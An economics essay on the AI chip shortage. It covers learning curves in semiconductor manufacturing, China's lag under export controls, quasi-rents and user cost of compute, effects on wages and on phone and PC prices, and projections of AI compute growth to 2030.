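A company with money, machines and a guaranteed customer still has to learn to make chips that work. Economists call the fall in costs that comes with experience "learning by doing" and measure it by how much unit cost falls each time a producer's cumulative output doubles.

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) used quarterly data on seven generations of DRAM between 1974 and 1992 and found that costs fell by 20% on average with each doubling of cumulative output. The usual estimate had been 28%, based on simple averages of prices and output between 1964 and 1975. Most of the learning takes the form of higher yields. As many as 90% of units may be faulty early in a chip's life, but that share can fall below 10% with experience.

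At a 20% learning rate, the cost of a chip falls by 20% each time total output doubles, so cost is proportional to total output to the power of −0.32. A new line that makes the same number of chips every month reaches these doublings after two, four, eight and 16 months, when a chip costs 80%, 64%, 51% and 41% of what it did at the end of the first month. Costs fall quickly at first, but later reductions take a long time, and paying more for chips does little to speed them up.

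Firms also learn from their rivals' experience. Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learns three times as much from a chip of its own as from one made by another firm, and that it learns as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. Suppose an established firm has made 64 million chips of one generation and a newcomer has made one million. If the newcomer learned nothing from its rival, its cost per chip would be 3.8 times as high. If each of the rival's chips counts for a third as much as one of the newcomer's own, the newcomer's cost is only about 40% higher. A newcomer is therefore at a much greater disadvantage if it cannot study what other firms do.

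More recent data on logic chips give a similar rate. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2024) estimates that costs fall by about 22% with each doubling, based on a survey of what chip designers paid for wafers from 2004 to 2019. The two studies differ on whether experience carries over to the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found weak effects in only two of seven DRAM generations. Goldberg and colleagues found that foundries do learn across technologies, which would help explain why TSMC has stayed ahead for so long.

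Goldberg and colleagues also found that a lot of learning crosses borders, but they do not think this happens automatically. Chip designers work with foundries in several countries, toolmakers sell improved machines to all of them, and companies license technology and hire foreign engineers. Some of the gains the model attributes to learning may come from better lithography machines. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes falling costs more to deliberate work on yields than to the number of wafers produced. It adds that some of the knowledge is lost when a company moves a process away from where it was developed.

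A company can reduce that loss by moving people along with the process, as TSMC did when it sent technicians to Arizona. As of September 2024, the fab was reportedly on track for its 2025 targets, although many sceptics had expected it to fail (Goldberg, 2024). The need for know-how therefore slows a new site less when the owner already has that know-how.

### China without EUV

China has money, engineers and a very large market, but it has to reproduce much of this capital itself because the United States and its allies restrict what it can buy. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that developed a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Relative to the size of its market, China's subsidies were similar to those of other countries. Goldberg and colleagues attribute China's slower progress largely to having less access to foreign technology than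 Taiwan and South Korea had.

The export controls cover EUV machines, various other tools and HBM. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, can't legally have its chips made at TSMC, so it relies on SMIC, China's largest foundry. SMIC prints its finest layers with deep-ultraviolet machines, splitting one dense pattern across several exposures. This takes more machine time and creates more chances for error. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects China's own advanced lithography machines to arrive only after 2030, and SMIC to stay at or behind roughly the 5 nanometre level until then.

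SMIC does not publish its yields. To illustrate the problem, Epoch AI assumes that 70% of the 137-square-millimetre dies for a Huawei phone chip work. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei has moved to smaller dies for its AI chips, from about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C to about 400 in the new Ascend 950. On the same assumption, this would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, but each die would have less computing power.

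*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. Measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one Nvidia H100), Huawei's 1.5 million chips come to about 880,000 and Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to 23 million. Memory limits Huawei's output even more than logic does, and little of that output uses Chinese HBM, according to Epoch AI's breakdown.

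| Huawei AI chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled before the controls or smuggled since |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figures are speculative. The stockpile will probably run out this year. High demand has not brought enough supply in China either, where Huawei cannot meet orders and has therefore shelved its plans to sell AI chips around the world (Shilov 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

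But Chinese memory production is growing fast. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis expects it to use 30,000 a month by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. The table shows how this growth would change the gap between Nvidia and Huawei if Huawei used only Chinese HBM.

| Nvidia's output as a multiple of Huawei's | 2026 | 2028 |
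|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 | 11 |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 | 9 |
| Total computing power | About 200 | About 100 |

China closes most of the gap in memory quantity within two years, but the gap in computing power only halves because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Epoch AI calculates that even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028. China appears able to build more of the kinds of capital it already knows how to make, but it is much slower to reproduce the most advanced kinds. Export controls restrict several inputs at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the delay comes from restricting EUV alone.

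Huawei also plans to work around the missing machines by stacking two layers of logic, which fits more transistors into the same area without finer printing. Export controls don't cover most of the bonding tools this requires, and China has long experience in packaging. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and its first AI chip made this way is due in 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack logic two years earlier, using a far denser process.

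*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for Epoch AI published in November, estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye counted rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then worked out which chips Huawei was selling when each building opened. The site's estimated capacity is roughly 7% of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, updated on 27 November, lists Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower the figure to between 5% and 6%.

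One site is limited evidence about a whole country, though Cottier and Bye found only two others in China that probably match or slightly exceed it. Horinger is also weaker evidence about Chinese manufacturing than its location suggests. Nearly all of its chips are Ascend 910Cs, and analysts who took apart a 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

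## How a chip shortage affects profits, prices and wages

Buyers want more AI chips than factories can make, so the companies that make or own chips can charge well above cost. Economists call this extra return a quasi-rent when it goes to something whose supply can grow but hasn't yet. The economist Alfred Marshall developed the idea to explain how a machine can earn money much as land does.

### Rent on something people can make

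Nobody can make more land, so its rent depends on how much tenants want it. Marshall argued in *On Rent* (1893) that other inputs earn their income in a similar way during any period when their supply is fixed, "whether that be long or short". He wrote that the difference between rent and interest depends mostly on "the length of the period which we have in view".

An investor choosing between chips, ships and houses expects roughly the going rate of return from any of them. Once the money is in chips, the owner gets whatever the chips earn. Marshall called the income from such old investments a quasi-rent. It can be far below the normal return in a glut and is far above it in a shortage, which is the case that matters for AI chips.

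In *Principles of Economics* (1890), Marshall illustrated the idea with an imaginary shower of meteoric stones, harder than diamonds, that can cut any material. If all the stones land in one place and nobody can ever find more, their owners earn a true rent. If finding more takes a long search, the owners earn high returns at first, but in the long run a stone is worth what it costs to find one. If anyone can get more stones quickly at a steady cost, the owners never earn much above the ordinary return. AI chips in 2026 are like the stones that take a long search to find.

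A tax on land rent does not reduce the amount of land, but *quasi rent*, an article on Progress.org, points out that taxing quasi-rents eventually shrinks the supply of whatever earns them, because people invested in the hope of those earnings. A windfall tax on memory makers in 2026 could therefore make the next shortage worse, particularly because the same companies lost money in 2023.

### What a chip has to earn

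To tell whether a chip is earning a quasi-rent, one has to know how much it must earn for its owner to break even. The American economist Dale Jorgenson developed the usual formula, called the user cost of capital, in the 1960s:

yearly cost of using a chip = P × (r + δ − g)

P is the chip's price, r is the interest rate, δ is the share of chips that fail or wear out each year, and g is the expected yearly change in the price of an equivalent chip. If prices are expected to fall, g is negative and the cost goes up.

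Suppose a cloud company pays $40,000 for a chip and its share of a server. Interest is 8%, 7% of chips fail each year, and the company expects the price to fall by 25% as better chips come out. The yearly cost is

40,000 × (0.08 + 0.07 + 0.25) = $16,000

If customers rent the chip for 80% of the year, or 7,008 hours, that comes to $2.28 an hour. Another $0.40 for electricity and staff (also an invented figure) brings the break-even rent to $2.68.

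Actual rents for Nvidia's H100 on the computing exchange Ornn rose from about that level, $2.69 an hour, to $3.28 in the month to 7 September 2026, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. At $3.28, the company in the example would earn $0.60 an hour more than it needs, or about $4,200 a year per chip.

A company that already owns its chips keeps the quasi-rent, but one that buys chips now may get none of it, because other buyers see the same high rents and will bid up the price. At a rent of $3.28, buyers could pay about $50,500 for a chip and still break even. The quasi-rent then goes to the chip's seller, and some of it may pass to the seller's wafer and memory suppliers.

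Expectations matter as much as today's rent:

| Expected price change over the year | Break-even rent per hour |
|---|---|
| −40% | $3.54 |
| −25% | $2.68 |
| No change | $1.26 |

If buyers came to believe a shortage would keep chip prices steady, a $40,000 chip renting for $2.68 would look cheap, and they would bid its price up to about $107,000 even though the rent had not changed. For the same reason, chip prices could fall sharply on news of future supply, long before that supply arrived.

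### Korinek and Suh's model of scarce compute

The user-cost formula takes rents as given. Korinek and Suh explain where rents come from, and what happens to wages in the meantime, by dropping their earlier assumption that one kind of capital can be turned into another, such as a lorry into a chip. Capital is now specific to its task, so firms have to build new compute from scratch whenever AI learns new tasks.

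This makes no difference if automation is slow and steady, because investment keeps up with it. But if AI suddenly becomes able to do many more tasks, the compute for them doesn't exist yet, so people continue to do them even though machines could. Korinek and Suh suggested in March 2024 that the rapid rise of large language models might be such an event.

In their Proposition 13, as compute accumulates, each unit at first replaces workers one for one, and wages fall. Once compute has taken over all the new tasks, wages start to recover while the return on compute drops quickly. Eventually compute earns no more than any other capital, and firms go back to investing in all kinds of capital together.

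A small case shows the mechanism. Take the starting economy from Korinek and Suh's simulations, with one unit of labour and 4.6 units of capital that do 60.8% of tasks. Now let AI become able to do another 20%, leaving 19.2% that only people can do. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, the production function in the paper's proof simplifies to

Y = A ÷ (0.608²/K + 0.2²/C + 0.192²/L)

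where C is the amount of compute, A is 0.5, and K and L are other capital and labour. The formula applies once workers have left the new tasks. Before that, workers and compute share the new tasks and the human-only ones, 39.2% of the total, so the last two terms become 0.392²/(C + L).

| Compute | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of compute | Return on a unit of other capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
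| 0 | 2.14 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 2.74 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.26 |
| 1.04 (workers have left the new tasks) | 3.21 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| 1.25 | 3.35 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| 1.51 (returns are equal) | 3.48 | 0.89 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 2.08, with other capital at 6.3 | 4.36 | 1.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The first unit of compute earns 1.40, the same as a worker and almost nine times as much as a unit of other capital, because a firm's only alternative is to pay a person that much for the same work. As more compute arrives, the workers it displaces move to tasks that only people can do, and the greater supply of workers there lowers wages. By the time compute has replaced every worker in the tasks it can do, the wage has fallen by 46%. Output has risen by half, but workers' share of it has dropped from 66% to 24%.

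After that point, more compute no longer pushes workers into different tasks. It makes the automated tasks more plentiful and the human ones relatively scarcer, so the wage rises. New compute competes mainly with existing compute, so its return falls from 0.76 to 0.42, where the quasi-rent is gone. At that point the wage is still only 0.89, and it does not return to 1.40 until the total capital stock, including compute, is more than 80% larger than at the start.

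#### Slow chip supply delays both the fall and the recovery

In the model, fabs do not limit how fast compute accumulates, but the example can include such a limit. If the chip industry can supply 0.5 units a year, the wage reaches its lowest point after about two years and the quasi-rent disappears after three. If it can supply only 0.15 units a year, the wage reaches its lowest point after about seven years and the quasi-rent disappears after about ten. After two years, the wage is 0.78 in the fast case and 1.15 in the slow one.

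A chip shortage therefore delays both the fall in workers' wages and the later recovery, and it gives the owners of compute more years of high returns. Workers near retirement would do better if chip supply grows slowly, while those just starting out might prefer wages to fall and recover sooner.

#### Which assumptions matter

The recovery depends on how many tasks AI learns at once. In the example, the stages follow the order in Proposition 13 only if AI learns fewer than about 26% of all tasks. With a larger jump, compute becomes as plentiful as other capital while workers are still doing some of the tasks AI has just learned, so there is no middle stage. The wage falls to 0.5, as in region 2 of the basic model, until capital catches up. The paper states the order of the thresholds without this condition, though the formulas in its proof imply it.

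In the model, workers can also change tasks instantly and at no cost. A translator who loses work to AI can't immediately become a nurse, so real losses would be larger for some people and smaller for others. In a separate extension, Korinek and Suh give workers different skills, and those whom machines can replace earn much less than those who can still do harder tasks. They add that workers with more training have more to lose when automation reaches the tasks they trained for.

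The example leaves out improvements in AI software. If a better model lets the same chip do twice as much work, the effect is like doubling compute without any new fabs. But if the better model can also do more kinds of tasks, demand for chips rises. If AI could do another 5% of tasks in the example, the wage would reach its lowest point at 1.76 units of compute instead of 1.04.

### Who has earned the extra return so far?

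In the model, all the extra return goes to whoever owns compute, but in 2026 a large part of it has gone to Nvidia, which designs most of the chips. Nvidia made $65.3 billion in net income on revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, or 56 cents per dollar of revenue. The figures for the earliest quarter below come from Nvidia's results a year before.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Operating income |
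|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% | $21.9 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% | $36.0 billion |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% | $77.5 billion |

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of making its products, is 74.8%. The company charges about $4 for what costs it $1 to have made, although it must pay for research out of the difference. Its revenue has more than tripled in two years, while the margin has hardly changed. If Nvidia were simply earning a quasi-rent, the margin should have shrunk as more chips reached the market, unless demand grew just as fast.

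Nvidia's suppliers are starting to take a larger share of its revenue. The company expects a gross margin of only 71–72% on revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter, according to *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's regulatory filing. This implies that direct costs will rise by about 27% while revenue rises by 12%. Nvidia may try to pass the increase on to its customers. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which begins in early 2027.

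#### Memory makers

Memory makers' profits look much more like Marshall's quasi-rent. SK Hynix had an operating loss of about 24% of revenue in 2023 and an operating profit of 47% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025. It had the same two main rivals in both years, so a change in its market power can hardly explain the swing. A shortage can explain it, and the continued rise in memory prices through 2026 supports that explanation.

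By Epoch AI's estimates, HBM also made up about two thirds of what an AI chip's components cost in late 2025, compared with around half in early 2024. The increase is weaker evidence of a quasi-rent than the memory makers' profits are, because newer chips carry more memory. HBM's share would probably have risen even if the price per gigabyte had stayed the same.

#### Rents on older chips

An H100 normally loses value each year because newer chips do more work for the same money. But Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that H100 rents rose nearly 60% over the year to November 2026. 정 attributes the demand for H100s to companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. In September, an H100 rented for about 70% as much as an H200 ($4.56 an hour) and half as much as a B200 ($6.75).

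The exact rental rate is uncertain because there is no single market for chip rentals. In mid-October, one index of transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). 정 also notes that the rate can move from the mid-$2 range to over $3 within 30 days. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put newer chips higher at the end of November, at $9.52 an hour for a B200 and $10.85 for a B300. The B200 figure is 41% above Ornn's September rate, though the two may not measure the same thing.

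Rising H100 rents are good evidence of a shortage because no company controls the rental market. The advertised prices alone came from 34 providers, any of which could win customers by charging less. If Nvidia's market power were the only reason for high chip prices, a sudden jump in the rent on a four-year-old chip would be hard to explain.

Sing Tao Daily notes that some analysts instead attribute part of the increase to tighter credit. In the user-cost formula, higher interest rates do raise rents, but only modestly. Raising the rate from 8% to 12% in the earlier example would add $0.23 to the break-even rent of $2.68, or less than 9%. For interest alone to raise rents by 60%, the rate would have to rise by about 28 percentage points. But companies that can't borrow at all have to rent instead of buying, which could raise rents by more than the formula implies.

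The higher rents are also relevant to a dispute about cloud companies' accounts. The investor Michael Burry argued in 2025 that big tech firms were inflating their profits by overestimating how long AI chips would last. So far the H100 has held its value better than he expected. But high rents during a shortage are poor evidence of what a chip will earn once the shortage ends, so Burry could still be right about chips bought in 2026.

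#### Can the effect on wages be seen yet?

A chip shortage is probably not affecting average wages noticeably yet. Nvidia's data centre business sells about $430 billion of equipment a year at its October 2026 rate, while employers in the United States alone pay more than $12 trillion a year in wages and salaries. In the worked example, wages are lowest when compute does slightly more work than the entire workforce. Spending on hardware is only a rough guide to the work it does, but 2026 looks much closer to the top of the example's table than to the middle.

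Chip rents also suggest that most chips are not yet replacing well-paid workers hour for hour. When compute replaces workers one for one, its owner can charge what the workers would have cost. If an hour on an H100 reliably replaced an hour of work at $30, firms would bid the rent up to nearly $30. The actual rent is about $3. Many users surely get more than $3 of value from an hour, but the least valuable use that still gets a chip is worth only about that much.

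### What phone and PC buyers pay

People who never use AI are also paying for the shortage, because their phones and computers need the same kinds of memory as AI systems. AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take up about half of the capacity for DRAM and for NAND, the memory that stores files. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises IDC's December 2026 forecasts. The average phone prices for 2025 and 2026 and the number of PCs for 2025 are calculated from IDC's percentages.

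| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

If the forecast is right, buyers will spend about 13% more on phones in 2027 than in 2025 and get 25% fewer of them. PC prices would rise by 15.7% in 2027 alone, and PC shipments would be the lowest since 2005. Phone shipments have already dropped, falling by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026 to 255.3 million, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026).

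The cheapest phones are disappearing fastest because memory makes up a larger share of their price. Suppose a $150 phone contains $25 of memory and a $1,000 phone contains $80. If memory doubles in price, the maker must raise the cheap phone's price by 17% to cover the cost, but the expensive phone's by only 8%. IDC expects shipments of Apple's phones to fall by 2.8% in 2027, compared with 15.8% for Android phones, which include nearly all the cheap models.

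In 2025 manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) gives IDC's new forecast for 2027 as about 180 million, down from 285 million. These phones' share of the market would drop from 42% to 19%.

The loss of cheap models raises the average price even if no phone becomes more expensive. If phones under $200 cost $130 on average, the rest averaged about $690 in 2025. Changing only the numbers sold in each group gives an average of $585 in 2027. By this estimate, more than half of the forecast increase from $455 to $682 comes from people buying fewer cheap phones. The remaining increase is about 17%, within the 10–30% price rise that IDC expects from every major brand.

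A price index understates the loss to someone who would have bought a $130 phone and can no longer find one. Most of these buyers live in poorer countries. In February, IDC's Popal and Jeronimo (2026) expected 2026 phone shipments to fall most in the Middle East and Africa, by 20.6%. They also thought that phones below $100, a segment of 171 million devices, had become "permanently uneconomical".

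In February, IDC expected the average phone price to rise by 14% in 2026, but it now expects a rise of 28.7%. Its February forecast was also for memory prices to stabilise by mid-2027 and phone shipments to grow by 2% that year. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that analysts do not expect PC sales to rebound even if AI spending falls.

### Will the high returns last?

A quasi-rent disappears as supply grows, but profits from market power can last much longer because something other than a lack of factories keeps competitors out. For Nvidia, that could be its software, which many AI developers already know how to use, or its hold on the supply chain. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. Those commitments help suppliers expand, but they also leave fewer wafers and less memory for other chip designers.

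Nvidia probably earns both kinds of return. Its gross margin was already about 65% in the year to January 2022, before ChatGPT and the present shortage, so a large part of the margin can't come from the shortage. If the margin returned to 65% and costs stayed the same, Nvidia's prices would fall by about 28%. Cloud companies would save a lot, but far less than if Nvidia sold its chips for what they cost to make.

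The evidence for a quasi-rent is stronger for memory chips, whose makers were losing money as recently as 2023 and are now expanding. But their high returns could last if they add capacity more slowly than demand grows.

Later data on prices and quantities together should help to separate the two explanations. Quantities are needed because prices would also fall if demand for AI collapsed, and we would learn little from that fall about why prices had been high.

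| What happens to prices and margins | What happens to shipments | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| They fall | They rise | New supply has removed a quasi-rent |
| They stay high after waiting times have disappeared | They rise slowly | Market power |
| They fall | They fall | Demand has dropped |

Nvidia's profit margin is a better indicator of scarcity than the price of computing power, which falls with each new generation of chips even when chips are scarce. But a lower margin at Nvidia doesn't necessarily mean that scarcity has eased. If the memory makers' margins rise at the same time, as may be happening now, the quasi-rent has only moved to them. Rental prices for old chips avoid this problem. If H100 rental prices start falling every year again while the number of chips in use continues to grow, compute has probably become less scarce.

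Nvidia's share price is a poor substitute for these measures. It has fallen by nearly half from its October high, perhaps because investors expect its profits to shrink. But AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) also mentions leadership changes and an accounting investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, either of which could lower the share price without any change in the chip market.

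The memory market will probably provide the earliest evidence of how long a chip shortage can last. IDC expects AI companies and other server buyers to get most of the new memory capacity until the second half of 2028, when phone and PC makers should see some relief. Some industry sources expect the shortage to last until 2029 or 2030.

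## How fast AI computing power can grow up to 2030

Computing power has grown fast despite the chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The number of EUV machines in the world's fabs is growing by less than 25% a year. Chipmakers make up the difference by giving AI a larger share of their wafers and by fitting more computing power onto each wafer. The first method has a limit, because AI's share cannot exceed 100%.

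### What the growth figures measure

Epoch AI estimates the number of chips by dividing each company's chip revenue by estimated prices, after assuming how sales divide between models. It then converts the chips to H100-equivalents by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second with the H100's. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

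Sales of AI computing power grew much faster in 2023 than they do now. Nvidia and Google together sold about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 (part of Google's quarter is missing from the data) and 534,000 a year later, a sixfold rise. The number of chips roughly tripled, and the rest of the increase came mostly from the H100 replacing the A100, which has less than a third of the H100's 8-bit speed. The chip counts are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that 422,000 H100s and H200s were sold in the last quarter of 2023, with a 90% range of 356,000 to 501,000.

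Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter.

Other figures measure different things:

| Measure | Growth | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Compute sold per quarter, 2023 | About 6 times a year | New chips, by peak 8-bit speed |
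| Compute sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times a year | New chips, by peak 8-bit speed |
| All compute sold to date, year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | Old and new chips, by peak 8-bit speed |
| Capacity to run AI agents, year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | Old and new chips, by how well they run agents |
| Largest single data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3 times a year | One site |

The stock of compute and the flow of new compute are growing at nearly the same rate. This happens whenever a flow grows quickly and steadily for several years, because recent sales then make up most of the stock. At 2.6-fold annual growth, about 60% of all the compute ever sold is less than a year old. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months. This record is growing faster than the total stock because companies are also concentrating their chips in larger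 data centres.

The 4.6-fold figure comes from Li's study for Epoch AI, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Li combines the sales data with an index of how well each chip runs trained models, which is called inference. The average unit of compute therefore became about 1.8 times as good at running agents (4.6 divided by 2.6).

Peak speed is a poor guide to this kind of work because a large model runs on many chips at once, and the chips often wait for data. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that Nvidia's Blackwell systems can run two Chinese models around 20 times as fast as the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Blackwell's peak speed is only two or three times Hopper's. TSMC makes both generations with much the same process, so most of the gain came from better links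 between chips, faster memory and other design changes.

### Why compute grows faster than the number of machines

Growth in compute is the product of three things:

growth in compute = growth in leading-edge wafers × growth in AI's share of them × growth in compute per wafer

Suppose the number of leading-edge wafers rose by 20% from 2024 to 2025. Epoch AI's detailed method puts AI chips' share of those wafers at 7% in 2024 and 10% in 2025, a 43% increase. Compute per wafer must then have risen by 46% to reach 2.5-fold growth, because 1.2 × 1.43 × 1.46 ≈ 2.5.

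Patel's figures suggest 46% is reasonable. He puts the 16-bit speed of the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second, Blackwell's at up to 2,000 trillion and Rubin's at about 5,000 trillion. The A100 has one logic die and the other two have two each, so speed per die rose by about 30% a year from the A100 in 2020 to Blackwell in late 2024, and by nearly 60% a year from Blackwell to Rubin. The dies are similar in size, so compute per wafer grew at roughly the same rates.

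Epoch AI's other estimate, that AI chips took about 11% of leading-edge wafers in both years, is harder to reconcile with these rates. If the share did not change, compute per wafer must have doubled in a year. Part of that could have come from a change in what Nvidia sold. In 2024 it sold about 960,000 H20s, a version of the H100 slowed to comply with American export rules. Each had 15% of an H100's 8-bit speed. If all of those had been H100s, Nvidia's Hopper chips would have provided 29% more compute from roughly the same number of wafers. As H20 sales ended, compute per wafer rose without any improvement in technology.

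The mix of AI chips being shipped can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. The total compute of those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, so the average TPU shipped was about 20% more powerful.

### How much room is left to reallocate wafers?

Production of AI chips could rise ninefold if every leading-edge wafer went to them, but that gain can happen only once. The real limit is well below ninefold, because AI processors need other leading-edge chips around them.

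Patel estimates that one gigawatt of Rubin systems requires 55,000 3 nanometre wafers and 6,000 5 nanometre wafers. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) He puts the power of today's racks at 120 to 140 kilowatts. At 140 kilowatts, a gigawatt would run about 7,100 Rubin racks, with 514,000 GPUs and just over a million compute dies. At 42 working dies per wafer, as in the H100 example, the GPU dies would take about 24,500 wafers, or 40% of Patel's total. The rest presumably goes into general-purpose processors, switches, network chips and other parts.

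On these figures, AI processors could take at most about 40% of leading-edge wafers, even if phone chip production stopped. That would be 3.6 times their starting share of 11%, rather than nine times.

### A projection to 2030

The projection below starts from the compute sold in 2025 and applies the three-part formula to each later year. AI processors' share of wafers grows by 43% a year, as in Epoch AI's detailed estimate, until it reaches a limit. The limit is the 40% just calculated in the high case and 25% in the low case, which would leave more than a third of the wafers for phones, PCs and other products.

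| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors' share of wafers in 2025 | 11% | 11% |
| Yearly growth in that share, up to the limit | 43% | 43% |
| Limit on the share | 25% | 40% |
| Yearly growth in leading-edge wafers | 15% | 25% |
| Yearly growth in compute per wafer | 30% | 50% |

Growth starts at 2.1-fold in the low case and 2.7-fold in the high case, on either side of the 2.5 that Epoch AI measured.

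| Year | Low: share | Low: growth | Low: compute sold (2025 = 1) | High: share | High: growth | High: compute sold (2025 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 16% | 2.1× | 2.1 | 16% | 2.7× | 2.7 |
| 2027 | 22% | 2.1× | 4.6 | 22% | 2.7× | 7.2 |
| 2028 | 25% | 1.7× | 7.6 | 32% | 2.7× | 19 |
| 2029 | 25% | 1.5× | 11 | 40% | 2.3× | 45 |
| 2030 | 25% | 1.5× | 17 | 40% | 1.9× | 84 |

If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 98 times their 2025 level in 2030, but they grow less than that in both the low and high cases. Once the share reaches its limit, growth comes only from more wafers and more compute per wafer, at 50% a year in the low case and 88% in the high case. Both rates are slow by the standards of AI but extremely fast for any other kind of capital.

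Sales in 2030 are five times as high in the high case as in the low case. Compute per wafer accounts for a factor of 2.0, the limit on AI's share for 1.6, and the number of wafers for 1.5. The largest uncertainty is therefore how fast chip design and manufacturing processes will improve, rather than how many fabs companies will build.

The projection assumes that memory keeps up with logic, which may be too optimistic. AI orders and supply agreements already take about half of DRAM capacity, so reallocating the rest could at most double AI's supply of memory wafers. Further growth in AI computing power would require new memory fabs, more memory per wafer, or AI chips that use less memory. The low case therefore seems more likely than the high one until at least 2028, when more of the new memory fabs should be running.

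### Patel's ceiling from EUV machines

Patel expects EUV machines to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. His estimate starts with the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin systems, which include 170,000 wafers of DRAM as well as the logic wafers. He says that a 3 nanometre wafer needs 20 EUV passes and that the total for all the wafers is about 2 million. With the rough numbers of passes used earlier for 5 nanometre logic and recent DRAM, the sum is:

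55,000 × 20 + 6,000 × 14 + 170,000 × 5 = 2.03 million passes

Patel assumes that one machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so it makes 75 × 8,760 × 0.9, or about 591,000, passes a year. At 2.03 million passes per gigawatt, producing one gigawatt's worth of chips a year takes about 3.4 machines, close to his figure of 3.5. He expects about 700 machines to be in use by the end of 2030. If all of them worked on AI chips, they could produce 700 ÷ 3.5, or 200 gigawatts' worth, each year.

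The arithmetic is sound, but the result changes a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Yearly ceiling |
|---|---|
| Patel's figures | 200 GW |
| Only the 600 or so machines already installed at the start of 2030 | 171 GW |
| 670 machines at the start of 2030 (ASML's plans up to 2028, then 110 more in 2029) | 191 GW |
| 100 passes an hour instead of 75 | 267 GW |
| 25% more passes per wafer | 160 GW |
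| Half of all EUV time for AI | 100 GW |

Patel acknowledges that he left out improvements in machine speed. Brighter light sources probably make 75 passes an hour too low an estimate for 2030, though more complex processes would cancel part of that gain. The assumption that AI gets every machine matters more, and Patel does not expect it to hold. OpenAI's Sam Altman wants 52 gigawatts a year by 2030, and Patel uses the ceiling mainly to show that this would take only about a quarter of the possible output.

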